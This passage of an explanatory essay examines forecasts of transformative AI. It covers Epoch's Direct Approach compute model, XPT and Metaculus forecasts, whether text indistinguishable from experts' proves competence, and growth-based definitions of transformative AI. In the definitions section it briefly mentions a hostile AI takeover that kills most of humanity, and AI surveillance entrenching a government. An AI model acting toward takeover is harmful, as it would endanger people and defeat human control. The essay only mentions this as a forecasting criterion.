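Convergence Analysis also varied the two numbers that Epoch's staff had guessed. Requiring the AI to fool a judge for ten times as much text moved the median from 2033 to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal one moved it to 2076. Changes in the other direction made much less difference, and the earliest median was 2025. The forecasting model already assumes that 10²⁵ FLOP wasn't enough, so there is little room for earlier dates.

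### What happens with the XPT's inputs?

The XPT's 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Hadshar put their forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch's model and kept the other inputs unchanged. The model's median date became 2065 with the superforecasters' forecasts and 2052 with the experts'.

Spending growth made the most difference. At the time, Epoch expected 34–91% a year, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied 6.4–11% and the experts' 5.7–19.5%. Algorithmic progress made almost as much difference, with the superforecasters expecting 0.09–0.2 orders of magnitude a year and Epoch 0.21–0.65. The XPT's ranges cover 90% of the probability and Epoch's cover 80%, but that doesn't explain gaps this large.

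Some forecasters thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others expected budget cuts at Meta and Google, or a shortage of text to train on. Some doubted that image recognition algorithms would keep improving so rapidly, and one team noted that nobody seemed to be submitting new results to the leaderboard that tracked this progress.

If Epoch's guess about GPT-4 is right, the superforecasters' spending forecasts were too low almost immediately. Their median for the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch's estimate for 2023 was $61 million. At 11% growth a year, $35 million would reach only about $530 million by 2050, whereas spending reaches that level in 2025 under Epoch's current inputs.

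So the dates of 2052 and 2065 don't deserve much weight. But the forecasters also had reasons besides spending to be sceptical about TAI. When the organisers asked the experts directly, they gave a 16% chance of TAI by 2070, compared with 65% from the model with their own inputs. The superforecasters' direct answer was 14 times lower than the model's. Both groups may have doubted, for instance, the compute requirement or the assumption that enough compute produces TAI. The direct question also defined TAI as world GDP rising at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, which is a different event from completing a large training run.

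### Checking the inputs in 2026

The different spending assumptions already make very different predictions for the cost of the largest training run in 2026:

| Inputs | Predicted cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Epoch, since October 2023 | $0.9–2.5 billion |
| Epoch, before October 2023 | $150–430 million |
| XPT experts | $67–86 million |
| XPT superforecasters | $40–43 million |

These predictions are so far apart that even a rough cost estimate could rule some of them out. But AI companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, and outsiders can't work it out from the companies' total spending on chips, because the same chips are also used for experiments and for serving customers.

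In the simplified calculation, the largest training run in 2026 uses about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Because algorithms improve, matching it with 2023 algorithms would take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The first figure would be easier to check if developers published the size of their training runs. The second is harder to check because someone would have to work out how much computation a 2023 method would need to match a 2026 model.

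Epoch's model also counts only the computation used in training. Developers now get better answers from AI systems by letting them do more computation while working on a problem, so the model could correctly predict the size of training runs and still misjudge what the resulting systems can do.

The model gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2025, and that year has passed without an economic transformation. This doesn't strictly contradict the estimate, because the model predicts the date of a training run rather than of its economic effects. Even if we discard the simulations in which TAI arrived by 2025, the probability of TAI by 2030 falls only from 57% to 52%.

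Epoch hasn't revised the published forecast to reflect any of this. The last entry in the change log, from March 2024, records that Epoch disabled the interactive version. The page still uses the original scaling law, although *Now this is forecasting* reported in May 2024 that Epoch intended to switch to the corrected one.

### What did the authors believe?

Epoch AI says the model illustrates what a well-informed extrapolation of current trends would predict. It warns that the model's output is not its authors' "all-things-considered" view of when TAI will arrive.

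Barnett was even more cautious about the original method. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he wrote that the most likely outcome was that it would turn out to be useless for forecasting TAI. He still thought existing models were probably worse, and hoped that something like his method could be a better foundation.

He also thought the timeline model was conservative in some ways, because it ignores the possibility that AI will speed up its own development by making the economy richer and research faster. In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that includes this feedback, full automation comes around 2040, or in 2053 if the effects of partial automation are left out.

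Barnett's own forecast was much later than the model's latest output. In May 2023, writing for Epoch AI, he gave an 18% chance of TAI before 2030 and a median of 2045. Part of the difference comes from the definition, because he was mainly forecasting an economic transformation. He also allowed for regulation, wars and other delays, and for the possibility that the model was wrong. Without major delays or disasters, he expected TAI within about 15 years.

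## Does indistinguishable text prove expert competence?

To turn a prediction error into a claim about ability, the Direct Approach needs an argument as well as a scaling law. For scientific research, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. With enough training computation, a language model predicts text almost as well as anything could.
2. A model that predicts text this well also writes so much like an expert that an expert judge needs about a paper's worth of its text to recognise it.
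3. If a judge needs that much text, the model's papers are about as good as an expert's.
4. Anything that writes papers as good as an expert's can do an expert's research.
5. Therefore, a model with enough training computation can do research as well as an expert.

Barnett and Besiroglu rely on Turing's assumption that indistinguishability implies competence, rather than setting out these steps. The reasoning is that if a model lacked some skill, its text would be worse somewhere, and a judge could use that to identify the model.

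The Direct Approach's most convincing example is software. If a model can write long, new code bases that resemble those on GitHub in every relevant way, including whether the code compiles into a working project, it must have learned basic programming "at least in some functional sense". That's hard to dispute, but software is an unusually easy case because anyone can test a program by running it, which isn't possible with a scientific paper.

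### How much can a slow judge miss?

The assumption that indistinguishable text proves expert competence is safest with an ideal judge who can read as much as they like. If that judge never finds a difference, any mistake in the model's text must be one that experts make just as often.

The Direct Approach sets a much weaker standard, since Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses a human judge who gathers evidence about 53 times more slowly than an ideal judge. If the human judge needs 5,600 tokens to become 90% confident, those tokens contain about 93 nats of evidence, of which the judge has registered fewer than two. An ideal judge would use all 93 nats and identify the model at odds of about 10⁴⁰ to 1. The model's paper is "indistinguishable" only because the human judge overlooks nearly all of the differences.

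The differences between a model's text and human text may be harmless. An ideal judge will eventually notice if the model uses "however" slightly too often and semicolons slightly too rarely, but no scientist would care about this.

The model's errors could also be serious. Suppose a paper has points where an expert never blunders and the model blunders half the time. Each point adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the model's loss. An allowance of 93 nats would cover about 134 such points, so an average paper would contain about 67 blunders.

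A defender of the approach could reasonably reply that no expert would read a whole paper before noticing 67 blunders. Experts presumably notice bad reasoning much sooner than odd word frequencies, so most of what they miss should be trivial. But a single slowdown factor doesn't capture this difference, since it discounts every kind of evidence equally. The reply also works only for blunders that a reader can see. If a scientist mislabels a sample or runs the wrong version of a program, the paper may still read well.

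### How slow are real judges?

Epoch's slowdown factor was a guess. The closest thing to a measurement is in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025). They collected 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from publications such as the New York Times and Scientific American, and had a language model write a counterpart to each with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Freelancers then read the articles in random order and labelled each one as human or AI.

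Four freelancers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, did about as well as chance, though they were quite confident in their answers. Five who often used them for writing were extremely accurate, without any training or feedback. A majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. These are the shares of AI articles that they caught:

| Source of the AI articles | Majority of five | Least successful of the five |
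|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17% |
| o1-pro, instructed to sound human | 100% | 0% |

The majority never mistook a human's article for a model's.

These results put a rough upper limit on *k*, the number of tokens a judge needs. In the GPT-4o experiment, the five judges were individually right about 94% of the time. The approximation that gives 83% accuracy for a judge who reads exactly *k* tokens implies that a judge with 94% accuracy has picked up about 5 nats of evidence. The articles had at most about 1,330 tokens, so *k* was no more than about 470.

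Converting *k* into a slowdown factor requires GPT-4o's KL divergence from human articles, which isn't public. If the divergence was 0.157 nats per token, like Chinchilla's under the corrected scaling law, the slowdown was at most 42, and if it was 0.05, at most 13. But if OpenAI's later training gave GPT-4o a very recognisable style, the divergence could be as high as 0.5, which would allow a slowdown of up to 133. So the study is compatible with Epoch's median of 53, but it gives some reason to suspect that skilled judges are faster than that median implies. Faster judges would mean a higher compute requirement and a later forecast.

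The study also casts doubt on Barnett and Besiroglu's prediction that each judge has a single slowdown factor that stays constant across models. One of the five judges caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, while the other four still caught at least 90%. If o1-pro's articles had simply contained less evidence, all five judges should have done worse. This is weak evidence against the prediction, since it comes from one person and 30 AI articles per experiment.

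A better explanation, from Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, is that people sometimes misread the evidence altogether. Russell and colleagues found this among inexperienced freelancers, who thought that humans were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences, when the opposite is true. They also treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas experienced freelancers knew which words the models overuse. A judge with the wrong beliefs can read forever without getting closer to the answer, so no slowdown factor describes them.

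None of this directly concerns scientific papers, and Russell and colleagues make no claims about them. Papers are formulaic even when people write them, so AI-generated papers might contain fewer of the clues that exposed the AI-generated articles. But an expert judge could also check the science.

### One false step

A low average error can hide a rare mistake that ruins the whole work. For example, one false step can invalidate an entire mathematical proof.

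Imagine a model that writes 5,600-token proofs exactly as a mathematician would, except that each proof has one step where the model may write something false and the mathematician never would. Here is what this flaw adds to the model's loss, compared with the 93 nats that a paper-length threshold allows:

| Share of proofs with a false step | Extra loss per proof (nats) | Share of the allowance |
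|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 2.30 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 4.61 | 4.9% |

A model that got 99 out of 100 proofs wrong would still have used only a twentieth of the error it is allowed. The average doesn't reflect how much each mistake matters, so getting the theorem wrong can raise the average less than using slightly unusual punctuation throughout.

A stricter judge doesn't entirely solve this. Suppose that half of the model's proofs contain a false step, that the step can be anywhere, and that an ideal judge checks every line and recognises the model at the first false step. Because the other half of the proofs are sound, the judge reads about 1.3 proofs on average, or roughly 7,500 tokens, before stopping. The model therefore passes the 5,600-token threshold against the best possible judge, even though half of its theorems have no valid proof.

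A longer threshold would be better evidence of competence. Sempere described the sufficient condition as needing "multiple papers" to tell the model from a talented scientist, which is stricter than Epoch's example of a single paper. In the proof example, you could conclude that no more than one proof in 20 was false only if an ideal judge needed about 17 papers. Epoch's staff chose a median of nearly four papers for *k*, but they combined it with a judge who overlooks almost everything.

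Sempere worried that clear giveaways make the formula's token count slightly inaccurate. But in the proof example, even a correct count is weak evidence about whether the mathematics is sound.

### Predicting text and writing it

Good prediction is also weaker evidence of good writing than it may seem. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text, revealing the right answer after each guess. Across 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people who each made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

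In a second experiment, 54 people saw a passage with two possible next tokens and gave the probability that each was the real one. The researchers used the answers to estimate how well people would do on the measure used to train models. By this estimate, people did worse than GPT-2, but some found the scoring confusing, and anyone bad at stating probabilities would look bad at predicting text. The first experiment was somewhat unfair too, since people aren't used to thinking in tokens. Its gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

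GPT-2 was probably better than people at predicting text, though it was certainly worse at writing it. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to give the right probability to every plausible continuation. A huge memory for facts and names also helps with prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could predict text better than people and still be poor at planning.

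This shows that an expert doesn't need a low prediction error, since a good scientist would miss the loss threshold by a huge margin and can still do science. It doesn't refute the Direct Approach, which requires a model to come close to the best possible prediction, not just to beat people. It supports Epoch's view that the threshold is an upper bound, but gives little idea of how far below it an expert-level model might be.

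There is also the mismatch, mentioned earlier, between the training loss and what a judge learns from the model's text. The loss includes the KL divergence

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where *p* is the probability that humans write some text *x* and *q* is the probability that the model does. In Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation, this gives the time a judge needs to confirm that a human's text is human. The time needed to catch the model depends on the reverse divergence, D(q‖p), which averages over the model's text instead.

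Rare giveaways can let a judge recognise a model faster than its loss suggests. Untested reasoning from the formulas suggests that a judge can also be much slower when the model leaves something out. Suppose one expert paper in 20 contains a really original idea, and the model has such ideas a thousand times less often but is otherwise perfect. The loss rises by 0.30 nats per paper, but a judge gains only 0.05 nats from each of the model's papers, because most human papers lack an original idea too. An ideal judge would need about 35 papers to recognise the model, and a judge who is 53 times slower would need over 1,800. The model would pass almost any test of indistinguishability while almost never producing the original ideas that automated science is supposed to provide.

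The training loss also doesn't measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes. During training, the model predicts each token from human-written text. When it writes its own paper, it has to continue from its own words, so a wrong assumption on the first page can affect everything after it.

### Web pages and scientific papers

Epoch AI acknowledges that its scaling law comes from internet text rather than scientific papers. It says its parameter guesses account for this but doesn't explain how. *Now this is forecasting* reports that Epoch sees no reason why the law would not extend to scientific text.

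The general relationship may well extend to scientific papers, but with different constants, which greatly affect how much computation is needed. If a model's KL divergence on scientific papers were three times its average on web text, a judge would recognise its papers after about 1,900 tokens instead of 5,600. Under the original scaling law, restoring the 5,600-token figure would take about 1,300 times as much computation.

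Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, describes a more extreme case, in which a model's loss improves without any gain in ability. He tested two families of older models on school and college maths questions from MMLU. As the models in one family grew 240 times larger, their loss on the questions fell by 31%, but their accuracy stayed at about 20%, which is worse than guessing. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31% with a similar fall in loss.

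Much better models now do very well on MMLU, so this doesn't show a permanent ceiling. The numbers are also a bit suspicious. In another of Marín's experiments, two of the same models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before he altered them. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, so he may have used only 16 questions. It's still reasonable to draw the more modest conclusion that you can't infer a particular ability, which for the Direct Approach is doing science, from a falling loss.

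New discoveries make it harder to infer expert competence from indistinguishable text. If language is ergodic, a long enough sample represents the whole, but Sempere asked what "the whole" means. It might be every text people will ever write or every text they could write, but a model trains on neither. A paper that announces a real breakthrough differs from earlier papers in its most important content, so a judge who knew only the earlier ones might even count the breakthrough as evidence that no human wrote it.

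Despite these complaints, Sempere was fairly positive. He thought the assumptions about judges and language were reasonable approximations, and that most of the uncertainty was about whether the scaling laws would continue to hold. He also thought Epoch should publish the paper.

### Does a good paper require good research?

Before writing a paper, scientists choose a question, design experiments, collect data and abandon ideas that don't work. According to *Now this is forecasting*, Epoch replies that producing papers is "the hardest bottleneck" in automating science. One can also argue that a paper can't be good and free of fraud unless someone has done all the other steps properly.

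A model can match the text of good papers without being able to produce good papers. Suppose nobody could have predicted a drug trial's result better than a coin toss. When the best possible predictor reaches the results section, it assigns 50% to "the drug worked" and 50% to "the drug didn't work". Its KL divergence is zero because nothing earlier in the paper reveals the result. But if it writes the paper itself without running the trial, it will report the wrong result half the time.

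Even an ideal judge can't tell from the text alone whether the result is right. The judge would have to repeat the trial, and the definition of *k* counts only tokens. Letting the model run experiments would fix the problem, but its success would then depend on how well it uses laboratories and computers, which the scaling law doesn't measure.

Conferences have already reviewed papers written by AI systems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two prominent cases. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The company Intology says that ACL, a leading conference on language research, accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main 2025 proceedings.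 People helped to prepare that paper and respond to the reviewers.

These are real achievements, but acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted. If a mediocre paper has a 20% chance of getting in, a company that submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance.

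Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different test. They gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, extra computing power for experiments, and the open web.

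The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Beforehand, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

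The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tabular data got a 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the ones the human authors started with, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents could also get reviews from other AI systems. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

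The agent working on tabular data made the worst mistake. After several of its detection methods failed, it concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The whole paper depends on this inference, though it takes up only a sentence or two.

The study is small, with only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. The researchers repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for writing. Newer models have since come out, so this mid-2026 result may not last.

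The study provides evidence for and against the Direct Approach's argument. Bad research produced visibly bad papers, as the approach assumes. But the graders had spent months on the same questions and knew which experiments were worth running. A reviewer with a few hours might have missed some of the flaws. If only the few people who have already done the research can judge it, "expert judge" is a much higher standard than it sounds and would be hard to apply to new discoveries.

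### Competent but easy to recognise

Barnett and Besiroglu accept that a competent model's text may be easy to tell apart from a human's. This has become normal since they wrote their paper, because developers no longer rely only on teaching models to imitate text.

After that first stage, called pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely. This process doesn't keep the model's output close to human text unless developers add a penalty for drifting away, and drifting often helps the model get more correct answers.

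For example, suppose that human experts solve a type of problem 10% of the time. A perfect imitator would also solve it 10% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises the model's success rate to 90%, the model is nine times as likely as an expert to answer correctly, so a judge who starts at 50–50 and sees one correct answer will be 90% confident that it came from the model. The model then scores very poorly on *k*-performance because it is better than the experts.

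Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has a similar effect. It can write pages of working, try several approaches and check the results. If it solves a problem in 10% of attempts and can recognise a correct solution, 20 independent attempts give it an 88% chance of success. Its pretraining loss stays the same, because the model itself hasn't changed.

Kirgis and colleagues saw this on a small scale. In trial runs using Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the researchers didn't send them to the human authors. With reasoning switched on, the same model reviewed the literature well enough to impress the researchers. The papers still failed, but the literature reviews had improved without any further pretraining.

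Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's writing pass as human, either. OpenAI built o1-pro to reason at length before answering, and most of the experienced freelancers still recognised its articles, though they were a little less confident than before and had to rely on subtler clues. For example, the model used synonyms such as "notes" and "explains" where human journalists repeat "says". That habit has no bearing on whether a model can do research.

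Developers could train a model to drop such habits, which would make it harder to recognise but no better at science. A paragraph of instructions had much the same effect in the Turing test, where giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate. So a model's *k*-performance can now rise without its ability improving, or fall even as its ability improves. The pretraining loss, which the Direct Approach uses to predict both, may not change in either case.

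## How is economic transformation defined, and how much later is it forecast?

A definition based on economic growth sets a growth rate, and official statistics eventually show whether the world economy has reached it. It doesn't need a judge who can recognise a machine's writing, but someone has to translate "comparable to the industrial revolution" into a growth rate.

### From the industrial revolution to 30% a year

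The best-known conversion comes from Cotra's Biological Anchors report, which the user nostramus quotes in a Metaculus question. Annual growth in gross world product rose from about 0.1% before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would mean 20–30%, enough to more than double the economy in four years.

The growth threshold for transformative AI depends heavily on the starting and ending dates used to measure past acceleration. Metaculus' *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, a contest essay that uses forecasts from February 2022, gives rough growth rates of nearly 0.25% around 1500 and 3.5% over the last century. A rise from 0.25% to 1% is a fourfold acceleration and would put the threshold at 8–12%, while a rise from 0.1% to 3.5% is a 35-fold acceleration and would put it at 70–105%.

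Comparing growth rates by their ratio rather than their difference is also a choice. Growth of 1% is ten times growth of 0.1%, but the difference is 0.9 percentage points. Adding 0.9 points to today's rate gives 3–4%, which hardly anyone would call a revolution.

The XPT asked about output 15% above that of any earlier year, while Metaculus and Epoch AI use a threshold of 30%, the top of Cotra's range. At 15% a year the economy doubles in five years, and at 30% it doubles in 2.6. The comparison is with the highest earlier year, rather than the year before, so that a recovery doesn't count. If a war cut world output by 30%, a rebound of 43% would only return it to its earlier level.

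Cotra's definition also differs from these questions because her 20–30% is the growth that the software would cause if people used it everywhere it was profitable. If governments banned such software, it would still be transformative by her definition, but a question about GDP would stay open.

### Why would anyone expect 30% growth?

World output never grew by more than 6.6% in a year during the 60 years before the contest essay. The argument for much faster growth starts with a longer history, in which successive doublings of the world economy took 1,500, 320, 80, 40 and 20 years, by the essay's rough estimates. The doubling time then stopped falling.

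Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, attributes both the acceleration and the pause to population growth. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and buildings should produce twice as much, and the extra workers' ideas, which everyone can use, should raise output further. Economic growth accelerated while population growth did, then stopped accelerating when birth rates fell. AI workers could restart the acceleration, because manufacturers can make chips much faster than parents can raise children, and software costs very little to copy.

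Simple models of this process easily exceed the threshold. The contest essay describes one by the economist Robin Hanson, in which growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year once machines can supply labour. Barnett gets growth of more than 30% without any new ideas, by assuming that software is as efficient as the human brain and that people reinvest about 45% of world output in computing hardware. That is far more than the roughly one quarter of output that the world currently invests in everything, though cheaper chips would reduce the share needed.

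*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the odds of widespread automation followed by 30% growth this century at "about even", but warns that this prediction extrapolates economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. The models are a good reason to take 30% growth seriously, but they are little help in estimating its likelihood.

### What does a growth threshold miss?

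If AI killed most of humanity, output would collapse, and a question about rapid growth would never resolve. Barnett therefore gave Epoch AI's readers a broader definition. The year of transformative AI is the first year after 2022 in which at least one of these things happens:

- GWP exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.
- World primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.
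- Fewer than one billion biological humans remain alive.

The population condition covers a hostile takeover by AI. The energy condition covers the case where AI transforms the world but the change doesn't show up in GDP statistics. Energy use is easier to measure than the value of products that didn't exist a year earlier, but the energy threshold is harder to reach if efficiency improves. If output rose by 30% while the energy needed per unit of output fell by 10%, energy use would rise by only 17%.

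None of the three conditions mentions AI as the cause. A nuclear war could meet the population condition, and cheap fusion power could conceivably meet the other two.

The conditions also exclude some changes that most people would call transformative. A government might use AI surveillance to make its rule permanent while the economy kept growing by 2% a year. This could qualify as transformative under Karnofsky's definition, but not under Barnett's.

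Growth thresholds measure acceleration, but steady growth can also change the world a great deal. An economy that grows by 3% a year is more than ten times larger after 80 years. If growth would have stopped without AI, and AI alone kept it at 3%, AI would be responsible for about nine-tenths of the economy at the end of that period, even though growth never approached the 30% threshold.

These gaps make it important to know what counts as transformative AI in Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023). Barnett wrote the question with the user will_aldred, and it opened six months after he published his three conditions. Those conditions are therefore a natural guess at the resolution criteria, but this isn't confirmed. Longterm Wiki's own summary says the question is about AI that achieves decades of scientific progress in years. Its copy of the question has nothing under "Resolution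 Criteria", so the summary can't be treated as the rule for resolving the question.

The forecasts give some reason to doubt that people answering the question have Barnett's conditions in mind. In February 2026, the question had a median of May 2040, while forecasters on the GDP question gave only about a 25% chance of 30% growth by August 2038. Probably the two groups disagree, or many forecasters picture something less extreme than 30% growth. Otherwise, the other two conditions would have to account for most of the difference, which would mean roughly a 20% chance, by 2040, of mass death or of a jump in energy use that didn't show up in GDP.

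### How far apart are the dates?

These are the Metaculus forecasts for the main milestones. The range runs from the date forecasters give a 25% chance of beating to the one they give a 75% chance of beating:

| Milestone | Median, autumn 2025 | Range, autumn 2025 | Median, 26 February 2026 | Forecasters, latest of these counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 2027 | | | About 1,700 |
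| General AI | June 2033 | | April 2033 | About 1,800 |
| Transformative AI | May 2042 | April 2031 to January 2069 | May 2040 | 169 |
| GDP 30% above its earlier peak | January 2055 | December 2035 to 2123 | October 2059 | 114 |
| Energy use 30% above its earlier peak | August 2073 | April 2038 to 2175 | | 40 |

The February figures come from copies of the questions stored by Longterm Wiki. By October 2026, the median for general AI had moved to November 2030, so comparing that date with the February figures for GDP would exaggerate the gap.

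The gap between the median forecasts for transformative AI and 30% growth grew from just under 13 years in autumn 2025 to more than 19 years in February 2026, because the two medians moved in opposite directions. The GDP question's median moved by almost five years, but it had 114 forecasters both times, so a few people updating their forecasts may explain the change. Two other copies of the Metaculus question, with 156 and 161 forecasters, show gaps of about 12 years. It's reasonable to say that forecasters put 30% growth more than a decade after transformative AI, but the exact number of years doesn't mean much.

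The median Metaculus date for 30% growth is 26 years after the median date for general AI. Metaculus asks separately how long after AGI arrives world GDP will first be 25% above its earlier peak. In February 2026, the median answer from 66 forecasters was 4.07 years. The 26-year gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters expect AI to exist for a decade or more before it speeds up the economy.

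These numbers can both be right because the question about the delay assumes that both AGI and explosive growth happen. Suppose AGI arrives in 2033, with a 49% chance that explosive growth follows four years later and a 51% chance that it never comes. If growth comes, the wait is four years, but the median date for growth is "never". Raising the chance of growth from 49% to 51% would move the median to 2037.

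The ranges in the table show a similar pattern. Transformative AI and the jump in energy use are only seven years apart at the early end, but more than a century apart at the late end. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* gave a 25% chance that the jump would happen by December 2040 and about the same chance that it wouldn't happen before 2201. So most of the gap between the medians reflects doubt about whether AI will cause explosive growth at all.

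Forecasts on a more direct question support this. Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI, which leaves a 42% chance that it comes later or never. They also gave a 43% chance that world output would double within some four-year period before 2050, which requires average growth of 19% a year.

Forecasters also don't seem to expect growth to rise gradually. The median on Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) is December 2052, close to most of the dates for 30% growth. If growth rose gradually over decades, a 6% average should come long before a 30% year. But eight years at 3% followed by two at 30% average almost 8%, so a sudden jump would meet both thresholds at nearly the same time. Only 36 people forecast the 6% question, so this is suggestive at most.

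The same pattern appeared in 2022, when forecasters expected every date to be much later. The contest essay reports medians of 2055 for general AI and 2127 for 30% growth, a gap of 72 years. It tries to reconcile them by multiplying two probabilities, a 75% chance of general AI by 2090 and a 67% chance that growth would follow within 15 years. This gives a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2105, about two decades earlier than the forecast median. The essay suggests that growth might not follow if general AI was too expensive to copy, if it caused a disaster, or if 30% growth was too hard to achieve even with superintelligence.

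### The same forecasters with different definitions

The Metaculus comparison mixes differences between definitions with differences between forecasters, because mostly different people forecast general AI and GDP. The XPT is more useful here because the same groups gave forecasts for several definitions.

Its "advanced AI" question was similar to the one about general AI on Metaculus, but it replaced the model car with Montezuma's Revenge. A follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that is "fully substitutable for human labor", or that transforms the economy or the world just as profoundly. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports these median answers:

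| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI (15% growth) by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| 15% growth by 2100, in the same survey | 3% | 10% | 5% |

In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, but only a 2.75% chance of 15% growth by then. Heavily overlapping groups answered the two questions, and the deadline was the same, so the definition must account for nearly all of the gap.

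Superforecasters thought that even AI able to replace all human labour cheaply would probably not produce 15% growth by 2070. Dividing their median forecast for such growth (3.8%) by their median forecast for AGI (13%) suggests about a 29% chance of the growth by 2070 if AGI arrives by then. For all experts the figure is 64%, close to the 58% on Metaculus. These are ratios of medians, so they are rough, and AGI that arrived in 2069 would have almost no time to affect growth by 2070. But they show that superforecasters and experts disagree about economics as well as AI.

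Barnett puts the milestones in the opposite order. In a comment on his essay for Epoch AI, he said that transformative AI is a lower bar than full automation, since automating the bottlenecks to building more chip factories might be enough to cause explosive growth. Ranking the definitions by difficulty is therefore risky, because 30% growth could come before AI can do every job if Barnett is right, while AI could do every job without 30% growth ever happening if the superforecasters are right.

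Some of the differences come from wording. The AI experts gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2070 but a 5% chance of 15% growth by 2100. These answers are inconsistent, because the survey defined transformative AI as 15% growth, so the probability for 2100 should be at least as high as the one for 2070. The words "transformative AI" probably made the experts think about AI, while the question about growth made them think about the history of GDP. The survey also didn't reward accuracy, which may have made people less careful.

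Wording may also help explain the 56-year gap in the AI Impacts survey between forecasts for AI that can do every task and AI that can do every occupation. People who imagine an occupation may be thinking of licences, customers and physical work that they forget when they think of a list of tasks.

### Different forecasters with the same definition

Different groups of forecasters can give very different odds for almost the same event. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet Barnett that GWP will not exceed 130% of its earlier peak before 2043. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave Caplan an 84% chance of winning, implying a 16% chance of explosive growth. In July 2025, traders on the Manifold market *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* put the chance of nearly the same event at 45%.

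Here they are alongside some other forecasts of rapid growth:

| Forecasters | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 37 people | December 2024 | 30% growth before 2043 | 16% |
| Manifold | July 2025 | 30% growth before 2043 | 45% |
| Barnett | May 2023 | Any of his three conditions before 2043 | 47% |
| Metaculus, peak growth question | February 2022 | 30% growth before 2100 | 30% |
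| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 15% growth by 2100 | 2.75% |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | 15% growth by 2100 | 19% |

Metaculus users gave a probability about ten times higher than the superforecasters' low figure, even though the threshold in their question was much harder to meet. News about AI can't explain the gap, because the superforecasters made their forecasts just before ChatGPT came out and Metaculus users made theirs eight months before that. The two groups must have had very different views about AI or the economy.

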